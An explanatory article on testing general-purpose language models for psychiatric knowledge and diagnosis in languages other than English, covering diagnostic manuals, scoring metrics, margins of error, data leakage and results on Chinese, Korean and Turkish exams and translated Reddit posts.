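# Testing general-purpose language models on psychiatric knowledge and diagnosis in languages other than English

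## What these tests measure and how they are scored

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by predicting, one fragment at a time, what is likely to come next. It is trained on an enormous quantity of writing and acquires a good deal of the knowledge in it. A general-purpose model, such as OpenAI's GPT models, Meta's Llama, or the Chinese models DeepSeek and GLM, is trained for many uses, with no special training in psychiatry. Some research groups train such a model further on medical or psychiatric text, which makes it a domain-adapted model. Since about 2023, researchers have been testing how much psychiatry general-purpose models know and whether they can name a patient's disorder from a written description. Much of the early work was in English, but a growing part now uses Chinese, Arabic and other languages.

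Researchers usually run these tests because mental health workers are scarce. *Mental health and psychosocial support* (2025), a United Nations report prepared by the World Health Organization (WHO), gives a median across countries of 13.5 mental health workers of all kinds per 100,000 people, with fewer than 3 in lower-income countries and more than 60 in high-income ones. Psychiatrists are only a small part of that workforce. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Large Language Models on Mental Illnesses* (Zahran, Fouda and colleagues, 2025) tests models in Arabic and gives the shortage in Egypt as the reason, citing 2020 WHO figures of 0.84 psychiatrists per 100,000 people. A model that could suggest a sound diagnosis from an account of someone's symptoms could help a general doctor who has no psychiatrist to call on. But most Egyptian patients will describe their symptoms in Egyptian Arabic,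 and a good score on English text is weak evidence that a model would be useful to their doctors.

### How psychiatrists reach a diagnosis

Most psychiatric disorders have no blood test or scan that confirms them. The psychiatrist interviews the patient, takes a history of the illness and often speaks to relatives. During the interview, the psychiatrist also observes the patient's appearance, behaviour, mood, train of thought, memory and insight (whether the patient recognises being ill). Nearly all of this ends up as prose in the patient's notes. *Large Language Models for Psychiatric Diagnosis Based on Multicenter Real-World Clinical Records* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) left laboratory results, prescriptions and scans out of the Chinese hospital records used in its test, on the ground that psychiatric diagnosis depends mainly on described symptoms. Psychiatry therefore seems well suited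 to a program that handles only text, although the notes contain only what a clinician decided to ask about and write down. The model has no information about a flat voice or a long silence unless somebody recorded it.

The psychiatrist then compares the findings with the criteria in a diagnostic manual. WHO publishes the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), and the American Psychiatric Association publishes the Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders (DSM), now in its fifth edition, DSM-5. According to WHO's *Clinical descriptions and diagnostic requirements for ICD-11 mental, behavioural and neurodevelopmental disorders* (2024), its 194 member states have agreed by treaty to report health information using the ICD. They approved the eleventh revision, ICD-11, in 2019, and reporting under it began in January 2022, though much of the research in this field still uses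 ICD-10. Clinicians in the United States and most research worldwide use the DSM, according to *PTSD or not PTSD?*, a comparison of the two manuals' criteria for post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD).

ICD-10 sorts mental disorders into blocks, each identified by the letter F and a digit. Further digits narrow the diagnosis. For example, F20 is schizophrenia and F20.0 is paranoid schizophrenia.

| ICD-10 block | Disorders | Example |
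|---|---|---|
| F0 | Organic disorders | Dementia |
| F1 | Substance-related disorders | Alcohol addiction |
| F2 | Schizophrenia and related psychotic disorders | Paranoid schizophrenia |
| F3 | Mood disorders | Depression, bipolar disorder |
| F4 | Anxiety and stress-related disorders | Generalised anxiety disorder |
| F5 | Disorders associated with physiological conditions | Eating disorders |
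| F6 | Personality and behavioural disorders in adults | Emotionally unstable personality disorder |
| F7 | Intellectual disabilities | |
| F8 | Developmental disorders | Autism |
| F9 | Disorders that begin in childhood | Attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder |

The criteria are mostly lists of symptoms with a rule for counting them. For a depressive episode, ICD-11 requires five of ten symptoms, including depressed mood or a loss of interest and pleasure, while DSM-5 requires five of nine. ICD-11 is otherwise looser because, according to *Development and innovation in the ICD-11 chapter*, its drafters avoided exact counts and durations unless good evidence supported them, partly to leave room for cultural differences and clinical judgement. ICD-10 and ICD-11 require about a month of symptoms for a diagnosis of schizophrenia, while DSM-5 requires six months of continuous signs of illness,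 so a patient three months into a psychosis can meet the ICD criteria but not those of DSM-5. In such a case, a model that answers by DSM-5 will lose a mark on a test based on ICD-10.

Harder than counting symptoms is differential diagnosis, the business of telling apart disorders whose symptoms overlap. Low mood occurs in depression, in bipolar disorder and often in schizophrenia. Obsessions occur in obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) and sometimes in schizophrenia too, and there ICD-10 has a ranking under which the psychotic illness takes precedence. Psychiatrists do not always apply it. Boberg, Henriksen and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of psychiatric diagnoses in the 21st century*, gave written cases to 1,038 doctors who work in adult psychiatry in 19 countries. Each doctor received two of nine cases at random and picked a diagnosis from a list of 30. Two doctors who had read the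 same case agreed about 55% of the time. Some of that agreement is luck, since by the authors' estimate two doctors would coincide in 13.1% of cases by chance alone. Krippendorff's alpha, a standard measure of agreement, takes the luck out:

alpha = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) = (0.549 − 0.131) ÷ (1 − 0.131) ≈ 0.48

A value of 1 would mean perfect agreement and 0 no more than chance. The doctors chose the designers' diagnosis 66% of the time, and years of experience made no significant difference. Disagreements with the designers were concentrated in particular cases. Nearly all the doctors (94%) recognised the patient with bipolar disorder, but for one patient with schizophrenia, 41% diagnosed OCD and only 37% diagnosed schizophrenia.

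Di Forti, Liccione and Scarpazza (2025), in *Inter-rater reliability of psychiatric diagnosis*, pooled 93 studies and found higher agreement. Their values of kappa, another measure that corrects for chance, ranged from 0.60 for PTSD to 0.73 for OCD. These figures seem to conflict with the view of Boberg and colleagues, who think their own figure is, if anything, an upper bound for everyday practice because all their doctors read identical facts. Part of the gap may exist because nobody told the 1,038 doctors to go through the criteria one by one. The pooled studies also differ a great deal, so neither result is strong evidence of a fixed level of agreement.

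The correct answer in a psychiatric test is a clinician's judgement or a group's consensus. A model that reasoned exactly like another competent psychiatrist would still lose marks wherever that psychiatrist disagreed with the answer key. A low score may reflect this kind of disagreement or plain error, and the score alone doesn't show which.

### From a patient's words to a score

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a rule for marking the answers. Each item has an input, such as an exam question, a social media post or the notes from a hospital admission. Researchers put the input in a prompt, which is the instruction to the model, and compare the model's answer with the reference standard. The reference standard is the answer the test counts as correct, such as the answer in an exam key, a label someone gave the post, or a diagnosis from the patient's discharge papers. The score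 is the share of answers that match, or some refinement of it.

*Evaluation of large language models on mental health* (Xu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) uses the simplest form of the procedure. A program read exam questions and posts from a spreadsheet, put each one into a task-specific prompt, sent it to 15 models in turn and kept the first response. All the models ran on their default settings. This method needs few queries and treats every model alike, but a model's answer to the same question can vary between attempts, and a single response doesn't show how much.

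The wording of the prompt also affects scores. In zero-shot prompting, the model gets no worked examples. Sun and colleagues used a single sentence in Chinese that asked for "the most likely diagnosis based on the following patient information", and argued that a busy clinician would ask in much the same way. In few-shot prompting, the prompt includes a few solved examples, which may teach the model something about the task or only show it the expected format. Format matters because a model can recognise depression and still score nothing if the marking program cannot find a permitted label in its reply.

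Free-text diagnoses need a human marker or a rule for scoring near misses. In the study by Sun and colleagues, two psychiatrists who did not know which model had produced which answer gave each reply two points for an exact ICD-10 match, one for a close answer (such as "anxiety disorder" for a patient with generalised anxiety disorder) and none otherwise. Exact-match accuracy is the share of cases in which the answer fully matches the reference standard, so it counts only the two-point answers. A lenient count also includes the one-point answers, which raises GPT-4's score in that study from 72% to 88%. Two published scores are therefore comparable only if they use the same count.

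Static tests give the model all the text at the outset. In a dynamic test, the model must first interview a simulated patient and then make a diagnosis from what it learns. Static tests therefore don't measure one of the hardest parts of a psychiatrist's work, deciding what to ask next.

Any kind of test can suffer from leakage, which means that the input contains clues to the answer or that the model saw the test items during training. Publicly available exam questions may have been in the training data, while hospital notes may contain clues to the diagnosis. Sun and colleagues deleted the admission diagnosis from each record but left in the drug names, and they concede that a mention of lithium, a standard treatment for bipolar disorder, could reveal the answer.

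### The metrics

Accuracy is the simplest score and the easiest to misread, because it depends on how common each diagnosis is among the test cases. The natural check is to compare it with the majority baseline, the accuracy a program would get by always giving the most common diagnosis.

- accuracy = correct answers ÷ all cases
- majority baseline = cases in the commonest category ÷ all cases

The remaining metrics are calculated for one category at a time. For bipolar disorder, for example, a true positive (TP) is a bipolar patient whom the model calls bipolar, a false positive (FP) is someone with another disorder whom it calls bipolar, and a false negative (FN) is a bipolar patient whom it misses.

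- precision = TP ÷ (TP + FP)
- recall = TP ÷ (TP + FN)
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Precision falls when the model hands out a diagnosis too freely, recall falls when it overlooks patients, and F1 is low if either of them is low. To get one number for the whole test, researchers average over the categories:

- balanced accuracy = sum of the categories' recalls ÷ number of categories
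- macro F1 = sum of the categories' F1 scores ÷ number of categories
- weighted F1 = the same average, with each category counted in proportion to its number of cases

In an invented example, 90 of 100 patients have depression and 10 have bipolar disorder. Model A answers "depression" every time, so it gets 90 right but misses all 10 bipolar patients. Model B recognises 8 of the 10 bipolar patients but also calls 12 of the depressed patients bipolar, so it gets 78 + 8 = 86 right.

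| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90% | 86% |
| Majority baseline | 90% | 90% |
| Recall, depression | 100% | 87% |
| Recall, bipolar disorder | 0% | 80% |
| Precision, bipolar disorder | none (counted as 0) | 40% |
| Balanced accuracy | 50% | 83% |
| Weighted F1 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| Macro F1 | 0.47 | 0.73 |

Model A has the higher accuracy, but it misdiagnosed every bipolar patient and would have scored the same 90% by answering "depression" every time. Balanced accuracy makes this failure clear, because any fixed answer scores 50% when there are two categories. Weighted F1 hardly reflects it, because the depressed patients dominate that score just as they dominate accuracy. Model B is not clearly fit for clinical use either, since six in ten of its bipolar diagnoses are wrong and the two disorders call for different drugs.

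Macro F1 has the opposite weakness, because it gives a category with a handful of patients the same weight as one with thousands. Of the 9,923 patients in the records that Sun and colleagues collected, 3,646 had mood disorders and 8 had developmental disorders such as autism. A single patient in the smaller group shifts that group's recall by 12.5 percentage points. When a benchmark contains very rare categories, it makes sense to read the scores for each category separately and to distrust small differences between models' macro F1 scores.

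In some tests, the model grades severity instead of giving a diagnosis, for instance no, mild, moderate or severe depression. Researchers often report the mean absolute error for these tests, which is the average number of steps between the model's grade and the reference standard, so lower is better.

### Why results in English may not carry over

A model's skill in a language depends on its training text, which for most well-known models was largely English. Sun and colleagues included GLM-4-Plus, which its developers had optimised for Chinese, partly to see whether this made a difference. Zahran and colleagues describe difficulties specific to Arabic: a single word can carry several grammatical parts, people write in regional dialects that differ from the formal language, and researchers have few labelled collections of text to test on. Most of the collections they found cover only depression,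 and it is often unclear from the documentation whether the people who labelled the posts had any clinical training.

Researchers short of material often translate an English test, so the distinction between native data, originally written in the test language, and translated data matters throughout this subject. Translation can introduce errors. Zahran and colleagues tried one of Meta's translation models, found that it invented content, and switched to Google Translate. Even an accurate translation reflects how the original writers express themselves. The Chinese diagnosis test of Xu and colleagues, for example, consists of translated posts from the English-language forum Reddit. It can show whether a model can handle Chinese sentences, but it has little bearing on how people in China describe distress. In many places, a patient may complain of tiredness or pain long before mentioning low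 mood.

Clinical practice also differs between countries. Hospitals in one country may code in ICD-10, while the psychiatric literature a model was trained on mostly uses DSM-5. Doctors in different places also vary in what they include in a history, how much detail they give and which abbreviations they use. When a model does worse in Arabic or Chinese than in English, the cause may be the language, the patients' culture, or a different and harder test. Comparing two unrelated benchmarks cannot show which.

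Studies test models in several ways. Exam questions test textbook knowledge. Collections of social media posts with labels such as "depression" or "suicide" test whether a model can recognise a condition in ordinary people's writing. Paired-language tests give a model the same items in two languages, which comes closest to isolating the effect of language. Hospital records contain real patients' diagnoses from their own doctors, but a clinician has already done the interviewing. In simulated interviews, the model questions the patient, who is played by a program or an actor. Some researchers also give the same cases to models and psychiatrists, or let psychiatrists work with a model's suggestions. Without such a comparison, it is hard to know whether 70% is a good score, because two doctors often differ over the same patient.

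## Examination questions on mental health

Exams are the easiest way to test a language model's psychiatric knowledge, because examiners have already written the questions and answers and a program can do the marking. *A Survey on Large Language Model Benchmarks* (2025) reports that the best-known benchmarks of this kind concentrate on China and leave a gap in multilingual testing. Most of the exams they use are for counsellors, who mainly help people with family, work and relationship problems, so they contain more general psychology than psychiatry.

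Xu and colleagues used publicly available questions from the 2023–2024 Counsellor Qualification Exam of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. In 744 of them one option is right, and in the other 200 several are. Mental disorders share one of the five theory topics with mental health in general, and a practical part covers counselling skills and psychological assessment. The 15 models scored as follows:

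| Model | One right option (744) | Several right options (200) | All 944 |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 84.27% | 64.00% | 79.98% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 81.45% | 52.50% | 75.32% |
| DeepSeek-R1 671B | 86.83% | 28.50% | 74.47% |
| GLM-Z1 | 78.90% | 52.50% | 73.31% |
| DeepSeek-V3 671B | 84.68% | 21.00% | 71.19% |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 73.39% | 57.00% | 69.92% |
| GLM-4 32B | 76.75% | 43.50% | 69.70% |
| GPT-4.1 | 73.52% | 50.00% | 68.54% |
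| GPT-4o | 72.72% | 44.50% | 66.74% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 71.37% | 38.00% | 64.30% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 69.35% | 30.50% | 61.12% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 64.52% | 39.00% | 59.11% |
| GLM-4 9B | 64.38% | 24.00% | 55.83% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 61.02% | 15.00% | 51.27% |
| DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | 35.08% | 14.50% | 30.72% |

The last column pools the two kinds of question. For QwQ, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, the sum is:

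- one right option: 84.27% of 744 = 627 correct
- several right options: 64.00% of 200 = 128 correct
- overall: (627 + 128) ÷ 944 = 79.98%

Single-answer questions make up 79% of the exam, so they largely determine the overall score. Xu and colleagues name QwQ and DeepSeek-R1 as the overall leaders, and their abstract adds GPT-4.1. In their results, however, Qwen2.5-72B finished just ahead of R1, and GPT-4.1 came eighth.

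The "32B" in a model's name means 32 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that hold what the model has learned. More parameters usually help, and the 1.5B model at the bottom of the table barely beat guessing. But QwQ outscored two models with 671 billion parameters, more than twenty times its size. QwQ is a reasoning model, trained to work through intermediate steps before it answers. R1 is also a reasoning model, so reasoning alone can't explain the result.

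### Which differences are larger than chance

Another set of questions from the same syllabus would have given slightly different scores. For a model with accuracy p on n questions, the usual 95% margin of error is:

margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

QwQ's score of 64% on 200 questions has a margin of error of about 6.7 percentage points either way, and R1's score of 86.83% on 744 questions has a margin of 2.4 points. The margin for the difference between two models' scores is the square root of the sum of their squared margins.

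| Comparison | Gap in points | Margin | Larger than chance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One right option: R1 671B over QwQ | 2.6 | ±3.6 | No |
| One right option: R1 671B over GPT-4.1 | 13.3 | ±4.0 | Yes |
| Several right options: QwQ over R1 32B | 7.0 | ±9.6 | No |
| Several right options: QwQ over GPT-4.1 | 14.0 | ±9.6 | Yes |
| Several right options: QwQ over R1 671B | 35.5 | ±9.1 | Yes |
| Overall: QwQ over Qwen2.5-72B | 4.7 | ±3.8 | Barely |
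| Overall: Qwen2.5-72B over R1 671B | 0.8 | ±3.9 | No |

This calculation treats the models' mistakes as unrelated. Models tend to miss the same hard questions, so the true margins of error are probably somewhat narrower, though working out by how much would require each model's answers to each question. But QwQ was singled out from 15 models after the results were known, which tends to exaggerate a lead. The margins also leave out any variation between a model's attempts. QwQ's first place is plausible, but it is based on only 200 questions.

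### Why the scores on multiple-answer questions fell so far

A model gets the mark on a multiple-answer question only if it chooses every right option and no wrong one. If a question has four options and the model judges each correctly with probability q, independently of the others, it gets the question right with probability q⁴. A model that judges 90% of individual options correctly therefore gets 66% of the questions right, and one that judges 80% correctly gets 41%. Four options allow eleven different answers of two or more letters, so a blind guess succeeds about 9% of the time, compared with 25% when only one option is right.

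All 15 models did worse on these questions, but QwQ's score fell by 20 points while those of the large DeepSeek models fell by about 60. By the same arithmetic, R1's 28.5% would mean that it judged single options correctly only 73% of the time, which is hard to reconcile with its 87% on the single-answer questions. The 32B version of R1, a Qwen model that DeepSeek trained further on R1's output, scored twice as high as R1.

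One possible explanation is that R1 knows less about the topics the examiners chose to test in this way. Another is that R1 may have chosen only the single best option, or written its letters in a form that did not match the key. Xu and colleagues do not separate the two explanations. Separating them would require counting how often each model left out a right option and how often it added a wrong one.

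Later results make the format explanation more likely. Dai, Hu and colleagues (*Psyche-R1*, 2025) ran R1 and QwQ on 3,863 questions that Hu, Dong and colleagues (*PsycoLLM*, 2024) had taken from China's national counsellor exam. On the multiple-answer theory questions, R1 scored 57.60% and QwQ 32.69%, the reverse of the order that Xu and colleagues found. R1 also led by more than 20 points on the ethics and case questions. Dai and colleagues calculated a second score that gives partial credit when a model names only right options but misses some. This raised R1 from 57.60% to 69.41% on the theory questions and GPT-4o from 24.10% to 45.07%, which means that incomplete answers accounted for much of GPT-4o's loss.

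Dai and colleagues also used *CPsyExam* (2024), a benchmark of about 4,000 questions selected from 22,000 in Chinese exams. GPT-4o answered 30.73% of the multiple-answer knowledge questions correctly with no examples in the prompt and 54.80% with five solved examples. Its score on single-answer questions rose only from 80.70% to 81.82%. The examples may have helped mainly by showing the model how many letters an answer can have, since five are too few to teach it much psychology. R1 also improved, from 56.98% to 66.58%, although Dai and colleagues write in their text that it did worse with examples.

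Still, some of the difficulty of multiple-answer questions is real. Even in the tests by Dai and colleagues, R1 scored 92.19% on single-answer theory questions and 35 points lower on multiple-answer ones. But the size of the drop depends so much on the prompt and the marking rule that the table's multiple-answer column is a poor guide to what a particular model knows.

### A larger Chinese exam set

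Researchers at East China Normal University, in *Evaluating Psychological Competency via Chinese Q&A in Large Language Models* (2025), collected 6,005 practice questions from two professional exams, 3,373 for counsellors and 2,632 for psychotherapists. In China, the psychotherapist exam is for medical staff with at least five years in mental health institutions. The psychotherapist questions deal with disorders, symptoms and drugs, and are closer to psychiatry than the counsellor questions.

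The best model was ERNIE-4.5, from the Chinese company Baidu, with 89.84%. Qwen2.5-72B got 85.66% and DeepSeek-V3 83.31%. The researchers then asked the models to answer the 3,432 questions that make sense without options in their own words. ERNIE-4.5 fell to 75.99%, DeepSeek-V3 to 65.36% and Qwen2.5-72B to 64.80%. A doctor asking a model a question won't supply four possible answers, so the lower scores are more relevant. However, the drop doesn't cleanly measure how much the options help, because the open questions are only part of the full set and another model, Qwen3-32B, marked the answers.

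The researchers compared each reasoning model with an ordinary model from the same family. On the multiple-choice questions, QwQ was no more accurate than Qwen2.5-32B, which scored 80.05%, while R1 was more accurate than DeepSeek-V3, which scored 83.31%. R1 has therefore outscored QwQ on two question sets larger than the one Xu and colleagues used, so QwQ's lead over R1 in their table may be largely due to their set-up.

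Asking models to reason step by step lowered their accuracy on the questions with answer options by 0.65 to 10.51 points in every configuration the researchers tried. Giving them five randomly chosen solved examples always raised accuracy, but by at most 2.63 points. The researchers conclude that most of these questions call for recall, so extra reasoning takes time and adds little. QwQ took about 156 times as long per answer as Qwen2.5-32B.

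They also hand-sorted 600 of the questions that the fewest models got right. Most of the errors were factual, such as invented names for methods of checking a test's validity. Others involved local conventions. For example, Chinese norms for the SCL-90, a 90-item symptom questionnaire, treat a total above 160 as a positive screen when each item is scored from 1 to 5. One question asked for the cut-off when items are scored from 0 to 4. The answer is 160 − 90 = 70, but most models answered 160. A model trained mainly on English text is less likely to have learned this norm, however good its Chinese.

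The answer key is debatable in a few cases. Most models classified a weekly group programme for adolescents, with eight sessions on fixed themes, as "structured psychotherapy". The key gives "group workshop", because "structured psychotherapy" has a narrower technical meaning. Another question asked for the percentile rank of someone who came 100th out of 1,000, and models lost the mark for choosing "90%" instead of "90". Both count as errors under the exam's rules, but they have little to do with understanding patients.

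### Exams in Korean and Turkish, and the part language plays

Chinese developers made all of the top seven models in Xu and colleagues' results. Dai and colleagues suggest that models such as GPT-4o did worse on their tests because the models' training text contained less Chinese. That is plausible, but a Chinese exam tests Chinese professional norms as well as the language, and these results don't separate the two. The gap is also modest on the simplest questions, the single-answer knowledge questions in *CPsyExam*, where GPT-4o got 80.70% and Qwen2.5-72B got 84.61%.

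In *Performance of Open-Source Large Language Models in Psychiatry*, Kim, Hwang and colleagues (2025) tested a model in Korean and English on 115 psychiatry questions from the Korean Medical Licensing Examination. Its developers had adapted it to converse in Korean, and with 7 billion parameters it was small enough for a hospital to run offline on an ordinary processor. It answered 37 questions correctly in Korean (32.2%) and 53 after translating them into English itself (46.1%). The gap of 13.9 points only just exceeds the margin of error of about 12.5 points. If the gap is real, the model understood Korean well enough to translate the questions but made better use of its psychiatric knowledge in English. However, the model was small and of an older generation, so the result is weak evidence about how the strongest models would perform.

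Newer models do far better on the exam questions in Çelik, Özer and colleagues (2026), *Artificial Intelligence in Psychiatry Training*. In October 2025 this Turkish team gave nine models 100 psychiatry questions: 25 official sample questions for the US medical licensing exam, 25 that they wrote to match the Turkish specialisation exam, and 50 new ones of their own. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94.0%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 92.8%, GPT-5 92.6% and the weakest model, Grok-3, 84.2%. The average was 95.6% on the Turkish-style questions and 83.8% on the American ones. The paper quotes the prompt in English and does not specify the language of the Turkish-style questions, so the 95.6% is good evidence that the models know the Turkish syllabus but weaker evidence that they can handle psychiatry in Turkish.

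The team asked every question five times, a day apart, and ran their main significance test on 4,500 responses. But repeating a question does not add to the number of questions tested. With 100 questions, the margin of error around a score of 94% is nearly 5 points, so the scores cannot reliably rank the top models. For GPT-5's 78.4% on the 25 American questions, the margin is about 16 points.

Repeated runs show that a model can have a high average score and still change some of its answers from one day to the next. Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 92%, but its intraclass correlation, which measures how well repeated runs agree (1 is perfect agreement), was only about 0.65. The correlation was above 0.9 for GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3.

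### Whether the models had seen the questions

Leakage is a particular risk with exam questions. The questions that Xu and colleagues used were public and dated from 2023 and 2024, while many of the models they tested came out in 2025. The East China Normal University set also consists of practice material from the web. The work of Dai and colleagues shows how easily such material gets into training data. To build a psychological model, they crawled question banks from Chinese educational websites and added about 8,000 questions from the training portion of *CPsyExam*, then tested the model on the separate test portion. They disclosed their sources, but companies that train general-purpose models also collect vast amounts of text from the web, and outsiders usually can't check whether it included a given exam.

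The effect of leakage on the scores is harder to estimate. R1 did well on one kind of question in the exam that Xu and colleagues used and badly on the other, although both kinds came from the same source and memorisation should have helped with both. The results from Çelik and colleagues also suggest that leakage did not have a large effect. The models averaged 92.1% on the 50 unpublished questions and 83.8% on the American ones, which had long been available online. The American questions were probably harder, with longer case descriptions, so this comparison does not rule leakage out, but it does show that models of late 2025 can answer new psychiatry questions about as well as old ones.

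A direct test would compare a model's accuracy on questions from before and after its training cutoff. None of these teams did this, so a score on published questions is best read as an upper estimate of how the model would do on a new exam.

### What an exam score predicts

High exam marks matter most if they go along with good diagnosis, and Xu and colleagues offer a first hint that they may not. Llama 4 Scout was the best model at recognising depression in their translated social media posts but came tenth on their exam. Two English benchmarks examine the question in more detail and with newer models. Because these benchmarks are in English, the weaknesses they expose can't come from translation or from a lack of training text in the test language.

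Fouda, Hassan and colleagues (2026), in *PsychiatryBench*, took 5,188 questions from psychiatric textbooks and casebooks and divided them into eleven tasks. Four of the tasks show the contrast:

| Model | Multiple-choice questions | Self-test exams | Diagnosis in the model's own words | Naming all of a patient's specific disorders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (reasoning mode) | 89.2% | 80.0% | 89.9% | 33% |
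| GPT-5 (reasoning mode) | 87.1% | 79.8% | 88.2% | 45% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 83.2% | 79.2% | 84.2% | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 81.7% | 80.4% | 86.0% | 31% |

The scoring rules account for some of the difference between the last two columns. For free-text diagnoses, another language model rated how closely each answer resembled the casebook's, and it can give a good mark to an answer that is nearly right. In the last column, a model had to list every disorder the patient had and no others. Sonnet 4.5 has the best multiple-choice score in the table but does worse in the last column than DeepSeek-R1, which is six points behind it on multiple choice. The sources are also published books, so leakage could have raised any of these scores.

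To avoid that problem, the team behind *MENTALBENCH* (2026) generated new cases. Psychiatric experts first turned the DSM-5 criteria for 23 disorders into a network of rules, including the rules for telling similar disorders apart. Three language models then wrote 24,750 patient descriptions from those rules, and experts checked a sample of 220. Each case comes with four possible diagnoses. The cases are of four types:

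- a complete, orderly summary like a medical chart
- an incomplete account in the patient's own words
- a case in which two diagnoses remain possible, so that the right answer is both
- a case with the detail that decides between two similar disorders

| Model | Complete summary | Patient's own words | Two diagnoses possible | Detail decides | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94.32% | 91.16% | 14.99% | 74.84% | 62.69% |
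| GPT-5.1 | 94.38% | 90.43% | 22.48% | 70.30% | 62.17% |
| GPT-4o | 74.61% | 79.97% | 40.25% | 48.30% | 52.43% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 93.85% | 83.10% | 52.75% | 18.25% | 41.66% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 92.87% | 84.09% | 52.51% | 9.20% | 36.85% |

The first column is the closest to an exam on the manual, and four of these five models score between 92% and 95% on it. On the cases where one detail settles the diagnosis, their scores range from 9% to 75%. GPT-4o is the worst of the five on the complete summaries but third best on these cases. Knowing the criteria may well be necessary for a sound differential diagnosis, but in this benchmark, scores on the criteria hardly predict scores on differential diagnosis.

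Openly available models such as Gemma and Qwen tend to keep both diagnoses even when a detail rules one out, while the commercial models choose one even when the evidence fits two. The instructions again explain part of this. For the last two types of case, the prompt told the models to choose one or more answers. When the researchers changed it to "choose only one" for the cases with a deciding detail, all the models they tried did well, so the models could often find the best diagnosis but not judge how many diagnoses the evidence supported.

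A clinic gives no such instruction, so the failure matters. But 62.69% should not be read as the share of patients a model would diagnose correctly. The designers chose to make more than half of the cases the fourth type, and the proportion in a clinic may differ. Language models also wrote the cases. In addition, a psychiatrist who could not decide between two disorders would normally ask the patient another question.

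## Social media posts labelled with a condition

Exam questions use professional vocabulary that people in distress usually don't, so some researchers test models on social media posts instead. Most often the posts come from Reddit, an American discussion site divided into topic forums such as r/depression and r/ptsd. The model reads one post and picks a condition from a short list, or answers a question such as whether the writer is suicidal. The reference standard is a label attached to the post.

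No doctor examined the people who wrote these posts. The label may be just the name of the forum or the majority opinion of paid annotators. To interpret a model's score, readers need to know how the posts were labelled, and papers that reuse a dataset do not always describe this correctly.

### A Chinese test made from Reddit posts

After the exam, Xu and colleagues gave the same 15 models two sets of Reddit posts translated into Chinese. The first came from the SDCNL dataset, which labels each post "suicide" or "depression". The second, 1,151 posts from the Dreaddit dataset, was their test of "depression diagnosis".

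| Model | Suicide or depression (SDCNL) | "Depression" (Dreaddit) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 69.53% | 61.51% |
| DeepSeek-R1 671B | 67.15% | 61.86% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 65.70% | 59.51% |
| DeepSeek-V3 671B | 64.45% | 69.59% |
| GLM-4 32B | 62.14% | 58.12% |
| GLM-Z1 | 61.54% | 63.60% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61.41% | 76.98% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 59.76% | 64.47% |
| QwQ-32B | 58.44% | 60.90% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 57.98% | 63.60% |
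| GLM-4 9B | 57.98% | 56.65% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 57.52% | 72.02% |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 56.07% | 56.39% |
| DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | 51.91% | 44.66% |
| GPT-4o | 49.93% | 58.73% |

Xu and colleagues give the size of the SDCNL sample as 1,517 posts, but their two categories, 787 "suicide" and 729 "depression", add up to 1,516. The majority baseline is therefore:

787 ÷ 1,516 = 51.91%

The smallest model got 787 posts right, the same as a program that always answers "suicide", so it probably gave that answer every time. GPT-4o got 757 right. The margin of error is about 2.5 percentage points, so GPT-4o may not be worse than the baseline, but it is no better. This is odd because its successor, GPT-4.1, scored highest. GPT-4o may have declined to classify some suicidal posts, or replied in a form that the marking program could not read, but the published figures are not enough to tell.

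GPT-4.1's lead over DeepSeek-R1 is 2.4 points, within the margin of 3.3. GPT-4.1 misclassified 462 posts. Xu and colleagues mention calculating recall in their methods but report only accuracy, so it is unclear how many of the 787 "suicide" posts GPT-4.1 missed and how many "depression" posts it called suicidal. These two mistakes have very different consequences in a tool meant to find people in danger.

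The table does not fully support the abstract's claim that DeepSeek-R1, QwQ and GPT-4.1 were better than the other models at both knowledge and diagnosis. QwQ came ninth of 15 in both columns. R1 and GPT-4.1 were the top two on the suicide test but seventh and eighth on the other test, where Llama 4 Scout and Gemma 2 led.

### How SDCNL got its labels

Haque, Reddi and Giallanza (2021), in *Deep Learning for Suicide and Depression Identification with Unsupervised Label Correction*, built the SDCNL dataset from 1,895 posts on r/SuicideWatch and r/Depression. They labelled posts from the first forum "suicidal" and posts from the second "depressed". Xu and colleagues probably used the original training set, since 1,516 is 80 per cent of 1,895.

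The label records which forum the writer chose to post in. The two categories are not alternatives in any diagnostic manual, since recurrent thoughts of death or suicide are a symptom of a depressive episode. A depressed person with such thoughts could reasonably post in either forum.

Haque and colleagues knew that labelling posts by forum was unreliable and tried to correct the labels automatically. Their program turned each post into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then sorted the posts into two clusters of similar text without using the labels. If the program assigned a post to a cluster with a probability above 0.90 and the cluster's label differed from the forum's, it replaced the forum's label with the cluster's. To test the method, the team took 500 Reddit posts that psychologists had rated for suicide risk and deliberately changed some of the ratings to wrong ones.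 The program consistently removed more than half of these errors.

One of their classifiers scored 72.24% on the forum labels and 93.08% on the repaired ones. The jump is less impressive than it looks. The classifier and the clustering program worked from the same kind of numerical summary of each post, so they would tend to agree whatever the writers' real condition. The repair also appears to have made the categories lopsided. If s is the share of posts in the category that the classifier was trying to detect, then:

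- share of errors = s × (1 − recall) + s × recall × (1 − precision) ÷ precision
- after the repair: 0.0692 = s × (0.0384 + 0.0532), so s ≈ 0.76
- before the repair, by the same sum: s ≈ 0.51

A program that always gave the more common label would have scored about 76% on the repaired labels. Xu and colleagues' sample splits 52 to 48, so it almost certainly uses the unrepaired forum labels.

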